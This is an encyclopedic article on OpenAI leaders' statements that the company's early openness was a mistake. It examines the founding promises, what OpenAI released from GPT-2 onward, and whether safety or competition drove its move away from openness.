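# OpenAI leaders' statements that early openness was a mistake

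## OpenAI's founding promise and the kinds of openness at issue

The founders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory and said it would share its research with the world. In 2023, two of them disowned part of that plan. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told an interviewer in March that the early approach to openness had been a mistake: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote something similar that year. In January 2025, however, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history by being too closed.

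OpenAI's founders were less definite than the company's name suggests about what they were promising and which of several things they meant by "open". Both points matter when assessing its leaders' statements that early openness was a mistake.

### Altman, Sutskever and Brockman

When OpenAI launched, Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, co-chaired it with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who had come from Google, was research director. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. He and Sutskever signed the launch announcement.

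By 2023 Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and Sutskever was chief scientist. Mollman (2023), in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*, placed Sutskever at the centre of the upheaval that November, when the board dismissed Altman and Altman returned within days.

In late 2026, Altman is still chief executive and Brockman is still president. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, Brockman now runs the company from day to day. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which guards its work more closely than OpenAI ever has. In *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, a Chinese-language article for the technology site Huxiu, 余 (2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence plans to release no products before it has built a safe superintelligence, and that the chip maker Nvidia got a rare look at its research as part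 of a multibillion-dollar investment.

### What the founders promised in 2015

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December in a short post with two sentences about sharing research. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share its patents, if it had any, with the world. It would also collaborate freely with people at other institutions, and it expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies.

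In the post, the founders encouraged people to publish but did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything or to releasing every model it trained. They did not mention trained models or weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model and allow whoever holds them to run it. The omission was natural at the time because models were small and another laboratory could often rebuild one from the paper.

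OpenAI's launch post originally said the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the sentence on OpenAI's own page now ends at "possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The older wording serves the company better because it shows the founders making an exception for safety from the first day. But the exception is in a sentence about who should have AI, and the two sentences about publishing, patents and collaboration have no such limit.

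At least one reporter described a broader promise than the founders had made. Higginbotham (2015) wrote in Fortune the same evening, in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

OpenAI's legal papers from these years vary in how firmly they bind it. Its certificate of incorporation, which Jonathan Levy signed three days before the launch, forms part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. Under the certificate, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" left the directors free to decide almost any case as they liked. In the registration form itself, OpenAI expressed a wish, writing that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

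OpenAI made firmer commitments in the application for tax exemption that it sent to the Internal Revenue Service in 2016. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report, quotes several passages from it. OpenAI said that it intended to make its research freely available to the public, that it would regularly release results on its website, and that it would share software it had developed "under open source software licenses". It also said it had no plans for commercial products or joint ventures with for-profit firms, though it later pursued both. (A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's mission had stayed constant while its way of carrying out that mission had evolved with the technology.) The application therefore supports the charge that OpenAI broke its word better than the launch post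 does. But it covers research results and software, and includes finished models only if a trained model counts as software. OpenAI also stated in the application that it meant to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

In private, the founders had not settled how much OpenAI would share. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their emails, which became public through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman and through OpenAI's own blog. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Three days before the launch, he and Musk were still trading drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs, and both versions gave the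 aim as disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible". The published text has the sentence with "safely" in place of that phrase. In the exchange over drafts, Musk also reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, but the researchers it was meant to attract saw only the public wording and not the founders' reservations.

OpenAI made some of those reservations public fairly soon. On an early mission page, written when it had 60 full-time staff, it said it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter. It was then publishing most of its AI research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce that publishing in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards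 research would become more important. It said this about five years before Sutskever called the early approach wrong.

### Five things called "open"

"Open" has referred to five practices in OpenAI's history. They differ in what outsiders receive and whether OpenAI can take it back.

Publication is the oldest kind of openness, and the one academics mean by the term. Researchers release papers, methods and data that explain how they built a model. This gives readers knowledge but not a working system. To use that knowledge, they need the computers, data and skill to rebuild the model, and only a few organisations in the world can afford to do this for the largest models.

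A laboratory that releases code may share a general research tool, the program that trained a particular model, or only the program that runs the model, and the difference matters. Even with the training program, an outsider still has to find data and pay for computing.

Releasing weights removes that expense. Anyone can download the file, run the model on private machines, retrain it for a new purpose or strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People in the field call this an open-weight model, and it usually comes without its training data or the full training method. "Open source" strictly describes software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. OpenAI's leaders use the term more loosely to mean releasing a model, its code or both, and much of the later argument depends on which they meant.

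A developer gives away much less by offering API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model over the internet and receive answers. The weights stay with the developer, who can monitor what customers do, charge them, and cut them off. This is open only in a loose sense, although it has given many people access to large models they could not have run themselves.

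Openness in the sense of sharing AI's benefits doesn't require any technical disclosure. OpenAI's leaders have relied on this sense most when accused of breaking the founding promise. Sutskever described it in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman on 2 January 2016, less than a month after the launch. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, and perhaps the medium term. Musk answered "Yup". That March, a fact checker for Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote in a draft reply that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for instance if a technology was potentially dangerous. He said OpenAI would in all cases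 give away "all the benefits of all of our research".

OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email in a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, as evidence that Musk had understood all along that the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a very broad range of tasks). The company gave three examples of shared benefits: the free version of ChatGPT, Albania's use of OpenAI's tools to speed up its accession to the European Union, and a project that had cut the cost of farming advice in Kenya and India a hundredfold. The emails show that the founders held this view early, so the company did not invent it for the lawsuit. But almost any firm with a free product and some customers who put it to good use could call itself open by this standard, which gives outsiders little to check.

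A laboratory that trains a model to design antibiotics could be open in five ways. It could publish a paper on the method and keep everything else private. It could release its training code without a paper or the model. It could release the weights without explaining how it made them. It could keep the weights and sell access by the query. Or it could do none of these, run the model privately and give the drugs away. The laboratory could call itself open in every case, but a rival, a safety researcher and a patient would disagree about which cases should count as open.

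### What OpenAI shared, from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has combined these practices differently for different models. The table lists only what the company released for its best-known language models, the kind of text-producing system that ChatGPT runs on.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | A paper, code to run the model, and the weights, smallest version first |
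| May and June 2020 | GPT-3 | A paper on the model and its training, then API access for selected developers |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Access through paid ChatGPT and an API waiting list, a report of test results, and code for evaluating models |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Weights under a permissive licence, code to run them, and a document on safety tests |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Access through paid ChatGPT plans, the API and Amazon's cloud service |
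| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Access through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API, and a document on safety tests |

The table leaves out smaller releases. In 2022, for example, between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI released both the code and weights for Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. For about six years the company released no weights for its language models, but it still released them for some other models.

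GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's current frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. OpenAI sells it by the token, a fragment of text averaging somewhat less than a word. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the API price as $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a chapter on data and training, but far more chapters on tests for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and computer intrusion. This roughly matches the forecast in OpenAI's charter that the company would publish less about how to build models and more about their safety.

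Free access is also limited. When OpenAI cited the free version of ChatGPT in March 2024, it ran an older model, GPT-3.5, and only subscribers could use GPT-4. The plans named in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise) are all paid, and Rojas's list for GPT-6.2 has no free plan either.

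## What Sutskever, Altman and Brockman said was wrong

Sutskever and Altman made their admissions within a month of each other in early 2023, but Altman disowned a narrower belief than Sutskever did. People tend to quote them as though they had said the same thing. Brockman does not appear to have called early openness a mistake, at least not in his own name.

### Sutskever's answer to The Verge

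OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page paper that included many test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details for both competitive and safety reasons. Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic AI, tweeted that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI".

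The next day Vincent reported Sutskever's reply to such complaints in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for the technology site The Verge. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He added that if you believe, as OpenAI did, that AGI will at some point be "extremely, unbelievably potent", it "just does not make sense to open-source". He called open-sourcing "a bad idea" and expected that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

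Sutskever said OpenAI's own past judgement was "flat out" wrong. He used milder terms for open-sourcing AI, calling it "a bad idea" and "not wise", and his argument was conditional on AI at some point becoming extremely powerful. People often shorten this to the claim that open-sourcing AI is "flat out wrong", which misapplies "flat out" and omits the condition.

Vincent twice quotes Sutskever's forecast about what would become obvious, once at the end of his remarks on safety and again, after an ellipsis, at the end of the answer above. Sutskever may have repeated himself, or Vincent may have used one sentence in two places. If Vincent reused the sentence, the admission and the forecast were further apart in the conversation than they look in print.

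A bigger problem is that Vincent asked about sharing research and Sutskever answered about open-sourcing, which is different. The critics Vincent quotes wanted to know more about GPT-4. Schmidt complained that nobody could tell where the model would fail without knowing its training data, and he compared it to a self-driving car with no experience of snow. OpenAI could have described the data in a few pages without giving anyone the means to run GPT-4. So a reader can agree that it would be foolish to release the weights of an extremely powerful AI and still think that OpenAI should have described its data.

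Sutskever was probably using "open-source" loosely, to cover both explaining how a model is made and releasing the finished model. He also did this in his January 2016 email, where he moved from open-sourcing everything to not sharing "the science" within three sentences. He told Vincent that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld its data for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters (weights). On this view, describing the data is part of explaining how the model is made, and OpenAI had no more reason to do that than to release the model.

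That position is coherent, but few organisations could afford to turn the recipe into a model, so it also needs an account of who could use papers and data and how much they would help. Sutskever did not give one in the interview. His stated reason, that AGI will be extremely potent, applies directly to the finished model. He may have been thinking of weights partly because Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online only weeks before.

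Sutskever's reason and his admission are also about different periods. If AGI will be too dangerous to release, OpenAI should not release it, but that doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to share work such as its 2017 project teaching software to play the video game Dota 2. Sutskever could have connected the two by arguing that early papers brought dangerous systems closer, or that a laboratory with a habit of openness would find it hard to stop in time. Both arguments are respectable, but Vincent's article includes neither.

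Sutskever said OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's details private because of competition and safety. He called both reasons "self evident" but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become the more important reason once it was easy to do great harm with such models. In Fortune (2023), on the same day, he again said that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He therefore called OpenAI's early openness a mistake because of the danger of future AI, but explained its secrecy about GPT-4 mainly by competition.

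Vincent also raised the possibility that OpenAI might be withholding details of its training data to avoid lawsuits, since developers collect much of their data from the web and a good deal of it is probably under copyright. Sutskever's remark that training data is technology was his answer to this. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that its data included no pirated material.

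Sutskever conceded that there was "merit" in the idea that open-sourcing models helps people develop safeguards. If more people studied the models, he said, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good". OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access for this purpose. He therefore saw a safety drawback to keeping models closed as well as a safety benefit, a trade-off missing from his statement that OpenAI had been flatly wrong about openness.

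### Altman's footnote on releasing everything

Altman had made his own admission a few weeks earlier, in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's February 2023 essay on how the company meant to approach the arrival of AGI. He wrote in the main text that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. In the footnote he gave two examples from OpenAI's history.

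Altman wrote that the founders had not expected scaling (getting better models by training larger ones with more computing) to matter as much as it did. When they realized it would be critical, they also realized that a non-profit could not raise enough money, so they changed the company's structure. He also wrote, "We now believe we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". OpenAI had gone from thinking it should "release everything" to thinking it should work out how to "safely share access to and benefits of the systems".

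Altman therefore presented the mistake as a young organisation's bad guess about the future, which is much milder than Sutskever's "flat out" wrong. He also kept more of the old approach than Sutskever did. In the same footnote, he said that OpenAI still open-sourced some things and expected to open-source "more exciting things" later. In the main text, he listed open-sourcing with API access as a way to get more people to use AI, which he thought would generally do good.

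He thought OpenAI had been wrong to want to release everything, but he still supported its aim of keeping the public informed about its work. He believed society would benefit hugely from understanding what was happening. He wanted "great scrutiny" of every attempt to build AGI and independent audits before new systems came out, and he thought major governments should have insight into the largest training runs.

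This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision, within weeks, not to publish how large GPT-4 was or how much computing had gone into it. Three years before, it had described GPT-3 and its training in a paper. OpenAI could have told governments and auditors in private, and perhaps Altman had that in mind. But the footnote was about society's understanding, and OpenAI did less to inform the public about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3.

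The founders may also never have thought that they should release everything. In November 2015, Altman planned a bylaw that would have let the board block dangerous releases. According to his email about it, which OpenAI (2024) included in a timeline of its dealings with Musk, the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Altman would not have planned this if he had believed in releasing everything regardless of the consequences.

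Altman was most likely describing the working rule for the early years and leaving out the exceptions. Sutskever's email supports this, because he too wrote of "sharing everything" as the policy for the time being. Still, OpenAI's account of its early openness has varied with the occasion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company's lawyer William Savitt told jurors in April 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that there was no record of any promise to Musk to open-source everything. Savitt was talking about promises and Altman about beliefs, so they may both be right. But saying "everything" helped Altman explain a change of mind, and would have made it harder for the company to defend itself against the charge that it had broken its word.

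Altman has also changed his view of what the mistake was. Less than two years after the essay, he said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about being open, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.

### The joint proposal of May 2023

All three signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short proposal dated 22 May 2023 about AI systems far more capable than AGI. They suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed them.

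They wrote, however, that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences, audits or similar burdens. They gave no figure for the threshold but indicated roughly where it lay. The systems that worried them would have "power beyond any technology yet created", while the risks of existing systems seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies".

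The proposal did not mention OpenAI's early openness or call anything a mistake, but it helps clarify Sutskever's answer to The Verge two months earlier. He had predicted that everyone would come to see "open-sourcing AI" as unwise. The proposal he signed in May suggests he did not mean all AI, because it accepted open-source projects below a capability threshold. GPT-4, then ten weeks old, seems to have fallen below that threshold, along with everything else on the market. This fits his admission that safety was not yet the main reason for secrecy.

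The three were writing about what the law should require of developers in general. A company may believe an activity should be legal without wanting to do it, so the exception did not commit OpenAI to releasing anything. They also did not say what would happen to an open-source project that crossed the threshold. It would presumably have to stop being open, because nobody can restrict the deployment of a file that thousands of people have already copied.

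### Brockman's record

Brockman came closest to a personal admission in December 2020, more than two years before the others. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), the interviewer paraphrased him as discussing the idea that making all of OpenAI's work public "wasn't necessarily a good thing". Brockman himself said OpenAI had realised that its systems become "dual-use" as they get powerful, meaning that people can use them for harm as well as good, so a developer could not just build something and leave the world to decide how to use it. He added that "there's no undo button for open source".

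He called the decision not to open-source GPT-2 the "canonical moment" in this change. OpenAI released all of GPT-2's weights nine months after it first described the model, so the decision only delayed the full release. He spoke of learning something as the technology grew stronger, which is different from saying that earlier releases had been wrong. He had already foreseen the lesson in his draft reply to Wired's fact checker in March 2016.

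The Information ran an interview with Brockman under the headline "OpenAI President on Musk Criticism: 'We Made a Mistake'" while Musk was planning a rival to ChatGPT. The mistake was that OpenAI had been slow to let users customise the chatbot, which critics accused of a left-leaning bias. The interview had nothing to do with releasing models or research, so the headline could mislead people looking for a statement from Brockman like Sutskever's.

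Brockman's only other statements were ones he signed with others. Besides the May 2023 proposal, he signed OpenAI's March 2024 reply to Musk with Sutskever, Altman, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. The five wrote that they had pursued OpenAI's mission "every step of the way" and that Musk had understood that it "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". They did not say that OpenAI had ever been wrong about openness, although two of them had said so the year before.

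This need not be a contradiction, since a company can hold to one mission and make mistakes in pursuing it. But the authors were answering a lawsuit, and admitting that they had been wrong to favour openness would have drawn attention to how much they had once favoured it. Their silence therefore isn't good evidence that Sutskever and Altman had changed their minds, or that Brockman disagreed with them. When Stratechery asked Brockman in 2026 whether he would have structured OpenAI differently, he replied that he saw no other way it could have got to where it was (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

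### Principle, timing or strategy

If OpenAI was wrong, it matters what sort of mistake it made, since different mistakes carry different lessons for other laboratories.

It might have been a mistake of principle. The founders thought spreading AI widely would be safe because, as Brockman wrote in the same draft reply to Wired, if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. If the theory is false, for example because attack is easier than defence, the founders' reason for wanting openness was bad from the start. Sutskever's "flat out" sounds as if he meant this kind of mistake, but he did not mention the theory when he spoke to Vincent. Altman still defended something close to it in his essay, where he counted "decentralized power" among the benefits of giving many people access to AI.

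A mistake of timing would be less serious. On this reading, openness was harmless while AI was weak, but OpenAI kept it up for too long. The reasons the leaders gave mostly fit this. Sutskever's argument was about what AI would become "at some point", Brockman's was about what happens as systems get powerful, and the joint proposal was about a threshold that nobody had yet crossed. But if OpenAI stayed open too long, the leaders should be able to say roughly when it should have stopped, and none of them named a paper, program or model that it should have kept back.

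Alternatively, the mistake might have been strategic, with openness as a means to some other end. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from Sutskever's 2016 email that OpenAI's openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". The email does have a clause on recruitment. When Brockman, Sutskever and the others quoted the email in their reply to Musk, they ended the quotation with an ellipsis just before that clause.

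Other emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* help explain why Sutskever was thinking about recruitment. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that it was "mostly important that our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire. In February 2016 he reported that OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Facebook was paying one of the people he wanted $800,000 a year, much of it in shares, and had made another a verbal offer of about $1.25 million. Because OpenAI was offering less than half as much, it had to attract researchers with something besides money. On the day of the launch, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was preparing large counter-offers, and Altman told Musk that the recruits were joking that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

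TheWrap's reading still goes somewhat too far. Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for sharing everything, but he did not say it was the only one. Brockman also told Wired's fact checker that OpenAI would do whatever most benefited the world, though he was drafting that for a magazine, so it deserves less weight than a private email. And if openness was a recruiting tactic, it is hard to see what was wrong with it, since OpenAI did hire many of the people it wanted, and a tactic that worked does not become a mistake when it is no longer needed.

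Altman's footnote suggests a better case for a strategic mistake. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI needed powerful ideas, which top people produced, and that large clusters of computers played "a less important role". By June 2017 he had come to think that what mattered was "the size and speed of our experiments", and a month later he was talking about hardware costs of up to $10 billion on the way to AGI.

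That change of mind affects the case for openness. Publishing helps a laboratory that is short of talented people, since researchers like to work where they can publish. But a laboratory that is short of computers needs investors, who will ask what it has that its rivals lack. The founders may have chosen openness because they misjudged what they would run short of. Altman presented scaling and openness as separate examples and did not draw this connection himself, but it would explain why he thought of the two together.

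### A planned change or a corrected error

Sutskever's 2016 email raises a more awkward problem for his statement. It was prompted by a message Musk had received that morning. The copy published by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", which suggests the writer was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The writer had seen Musk and Altman praise open-source AI in interviews, and he warned that this approach would not solve the safety problem and might make things worse. He linked to a blog essay on whether AI should be open.

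Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. He argued that if this happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to its goal.

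In January 2016, Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open and gave the danger of powerful AI as the reason. In March 2023, when OpenAI had become less open, he gave the same reason and said that the earlier approach had been wrong. These statements seem inconsistent, because ending openness as planned doesn't imply that it was a mistake to start with. If he thought the earlier approach was wrong, he must have meant something more, for example that OpenAI should never have been open or should have become less open sooner.

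Sutskever is unlikely to have been thinking aloud in his email, because he, Altman and Brockman all put the idea of future limits in writing within about four months. Altman had proposed his bylaw six weeks before the email, and Brockman wrote his cautious draft for Wired eleven weeks after it. The email was a quick reply among colleagues and not a policy, and Musk's "Yup" is the only answer to it in the archive, but these facts don't seem enough to remove the conflict.

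Sutskever may have used "we" to mean OpenAI as the public knew it, though this seems unlikely. On this reading, the mistake was in what OpenAI had led people to expect. Outsiders had heard a lot about openness and little about its limits, so the founders' plan looked to them like a reversal. But in the 2016 email, Sutskever treated sharing everything as a way to attract recruits, and it would have attracted fewer if OpenAI had said the sharing was temporary. If he regretted that, he was apologising for a lack of candour, and nothing else he told Vincent sounds like such an apology.

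The best explanation that reconciles these statements is that the founders always meant to share less as AI grew more powerful, but misjudged when they would need to. On this account, they assumed they had years in which sharing everything would do them little harm. The harm came early because progress came through large, expensive models that rivals were keen to copy, and OpenAI was slow to respond. This account also fits Altman's footnote, in which he treated openness as a failure of prediction.

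Sutskever doesn't seem to have been surprised by the pace of AI, which is the weak point of this explanation. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI has published, he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years there might be enough computing for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take two to four years more. That put the earliest arrival of AGI between 2023 and 2025. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020. When he told The Verge in March 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong, AI was not ahead of his timetable, and robotics was well behind it.

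## Safety or competition: which reason closed the models

In March 2023 Sutskever gave both competition and safety as reasons for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. Evidence from other years suggests that both motives were real and that their relative importance changed. Fear of misuse largely explains how OpenAI handled GPT-2, and it was one of several reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the weights. By the time of GPT-4, competition was the main reason for secrecy. Competition could also be a reason to release a model. Private messages from 2022 show OpenAI's leaders planning a release partly to hold rivals back.

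### Reasons and motives

A good reason for a decision may not be what caused it. Suppose a shopkeeper stops stocking fireworks because few people buy them. The street becomes safer, and he could truthfully defend his decision by saying so, but he would probably stock fireworks again if they began to sell well.

OpenAI may have kept its models closed for commercial reasons, but releasing them might still have been dangerous. Deciding whether powerful models should be open requires examining the danger itself. The company's motive matters for predicting what it will do when safety and profit conflict.

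Safety concerns and competitive motives usually lead to the same decision, since a laboratory that fears misuse will withhold its model weights, and so will one that wants to charge for access. The motives are easier to tell apart when they would lead to different decisions, as with harmless systems that rivals would like to copy, or releases that would hurt a rival without making anyone safer. Private messages deserve more weight than announcements, as do public statements that made the company look worse.

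OpenAI's founders saw a rival's success as a danger in itself, which makes their safety and competitive motives hard to separate. In a September 2017 email to Musk, included in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create one at DeepMind. People who believed this could sincerely see keeping a discovery from DeepMind as a safety measure. The belief was also convenient, because it would let them count almost any move against a competitor as a contribution to safety.

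### Before OpenAI had a product

In October 2015, two months before the launch, Altman suggested that he and Musk be the first members of a Safety Board. He described it as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, according to The Verge. A month later he planned the bylaw on dangerous releases. OpenAI had no models or customers to protect yet, and a veto over dangerous releases would have done little to help it beat DeepMind. The founders were therefore thinking about safety before they could profit from secrecy.

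Competition was also a factor early on. OpenAI showed its Dota 2 bot in public and wrote about it in 2017, but Brockman told the court in May 2026 that OpenAI had decided not to open-source the technology. According to Lopatto and Lawler's live coverage of the trial for The Verge, he said this was partly because DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet.

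Safety seems to offer little reason to withhold software that plays a video game, which is about as harmless as AI gets. The best safety argument would concern what the team learned from the project. Brockman testified that the first bot ran on 16 processor cores, and that it kept getting twice as good as the team doubled the number every week. If more computing reliably produced more ability, knowing that would help anyone who wanted to build AGI, including people OpenAI did not trust. But according to Lopatto and Lawler's summary, the reason Brockman gave was DeepMind's position. Their summary is brief, and Brockman was recalling a decision nearly nine years old. If this account is accurate, OpenAI was already withholding work from a competitor when it was still a pure non-profit with no product to sell.

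Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, made the competitive case against openness more bluntly. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. If it kept doing research in the open, he wrote, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free", since Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Karpathy no longer worked for OpenAI, so his email is weak evidence of its leaders' motives. It does show that this argument was circulating a few months before OpenAI's charter, which gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less.

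GPT-2 is the best evidence that safety mattered in practice. OpenAI (2024) described how it released the model in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that was studying open-weight models. In 2019 OpenAI was unsure whether people could use GPT-2 for malicious purposes such as writing phishing emails, so it released the model in stages and watched what happened. It saw no significant misuse and released the full weights.

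OpenAI named a harm, looked for it, and released GPT-2 in full when the harm did not appear. A company using safety as a pretext would not have needed to finish that process. But OpenAI wasn't yet selling access to its language models, so it lost no customers by releasing GPT-2. The episode therefore can't show what OpenAI would do with a model that seemed safe enough to release but was worth more closed.

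### Selling access to GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an API, which gave it a product to protect. In the announcement, by Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API rather than open-sourcing the models. Selling the technology would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides bigger companies could have benefited from them, whereas an API would make them available to smaller organisations. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could not adjust access to a model it had already released.

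OpenAI listed money first and misuse last, but it didn't say it was ranking its reasons, so the order is weak evidence compared with what each reason can explain. The models' size was a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. Small firms would have used the API, and universities or companies with enough hardware could have run their own copies. When OpenAI explained the decision again, to the US government in 2024, it quoted what it had written about money and misuse and left out the point about size.

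Money explains why OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. A customer with a copy of the model could have stopped paying OpenAI, and a cloud company could have sold access to it for less. OpenAI did not mention competitors in its announcement, but such competition would have limited what it could charge.

Fear of misuse also explains why OpenAI closed its models, and the company acted on that fear in ways that probably cost it revenue. It opened the API as a private beta (a trial for selected users) and approved both customers and their intended uses. Before developers' applications could go live, they had to pass a review of how open-ended and risky they were and who would use them. OpenAI said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It might have taken some of these precautions to avoid embarrassment, as any firm with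 an unpredictable new product would, but a company interested only in sales would have let people in faster.

Events later strengthened the case for keeping control. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, written about two years after the API opened, reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. OpenAI could learn this because it could see how customers used its models. By early 2024 it had also worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI pointed out that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. These are good reasons to choose an API, but nobody knew them in 2020, so they cannot have motivated the choice.

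In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed but published a paper on how it had built the model. Its stated reasons fit that policy well, because it could charge for access and cut off abusers without hiding how the model worked. They don't explain nearly as well why it hid such details about GPT-4 three years later.

OpenAI's commercial obligations grew in the meantime. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers about the company's agreements with Microsoft. According to the filing, Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and gained the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI. Before that, it had a licence to only one model. Musk's lawyers had reason to stress the commercial side, but if they described the terms correctly, OpenAI could no longer give away its best models without giving away something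 its largest investor had paid for.

### The plan to release a model in 2022

In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI's leaders soon worried that the start-up would do the same with a language model.

On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board about what he called the company's "open source strategy". Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a passage made public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to create a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought such releases would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder "for new efforts to get funded". Willison doesn't give the rest of the email or the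 board's reply. OpenAI released no language-model weights for almost three more years.

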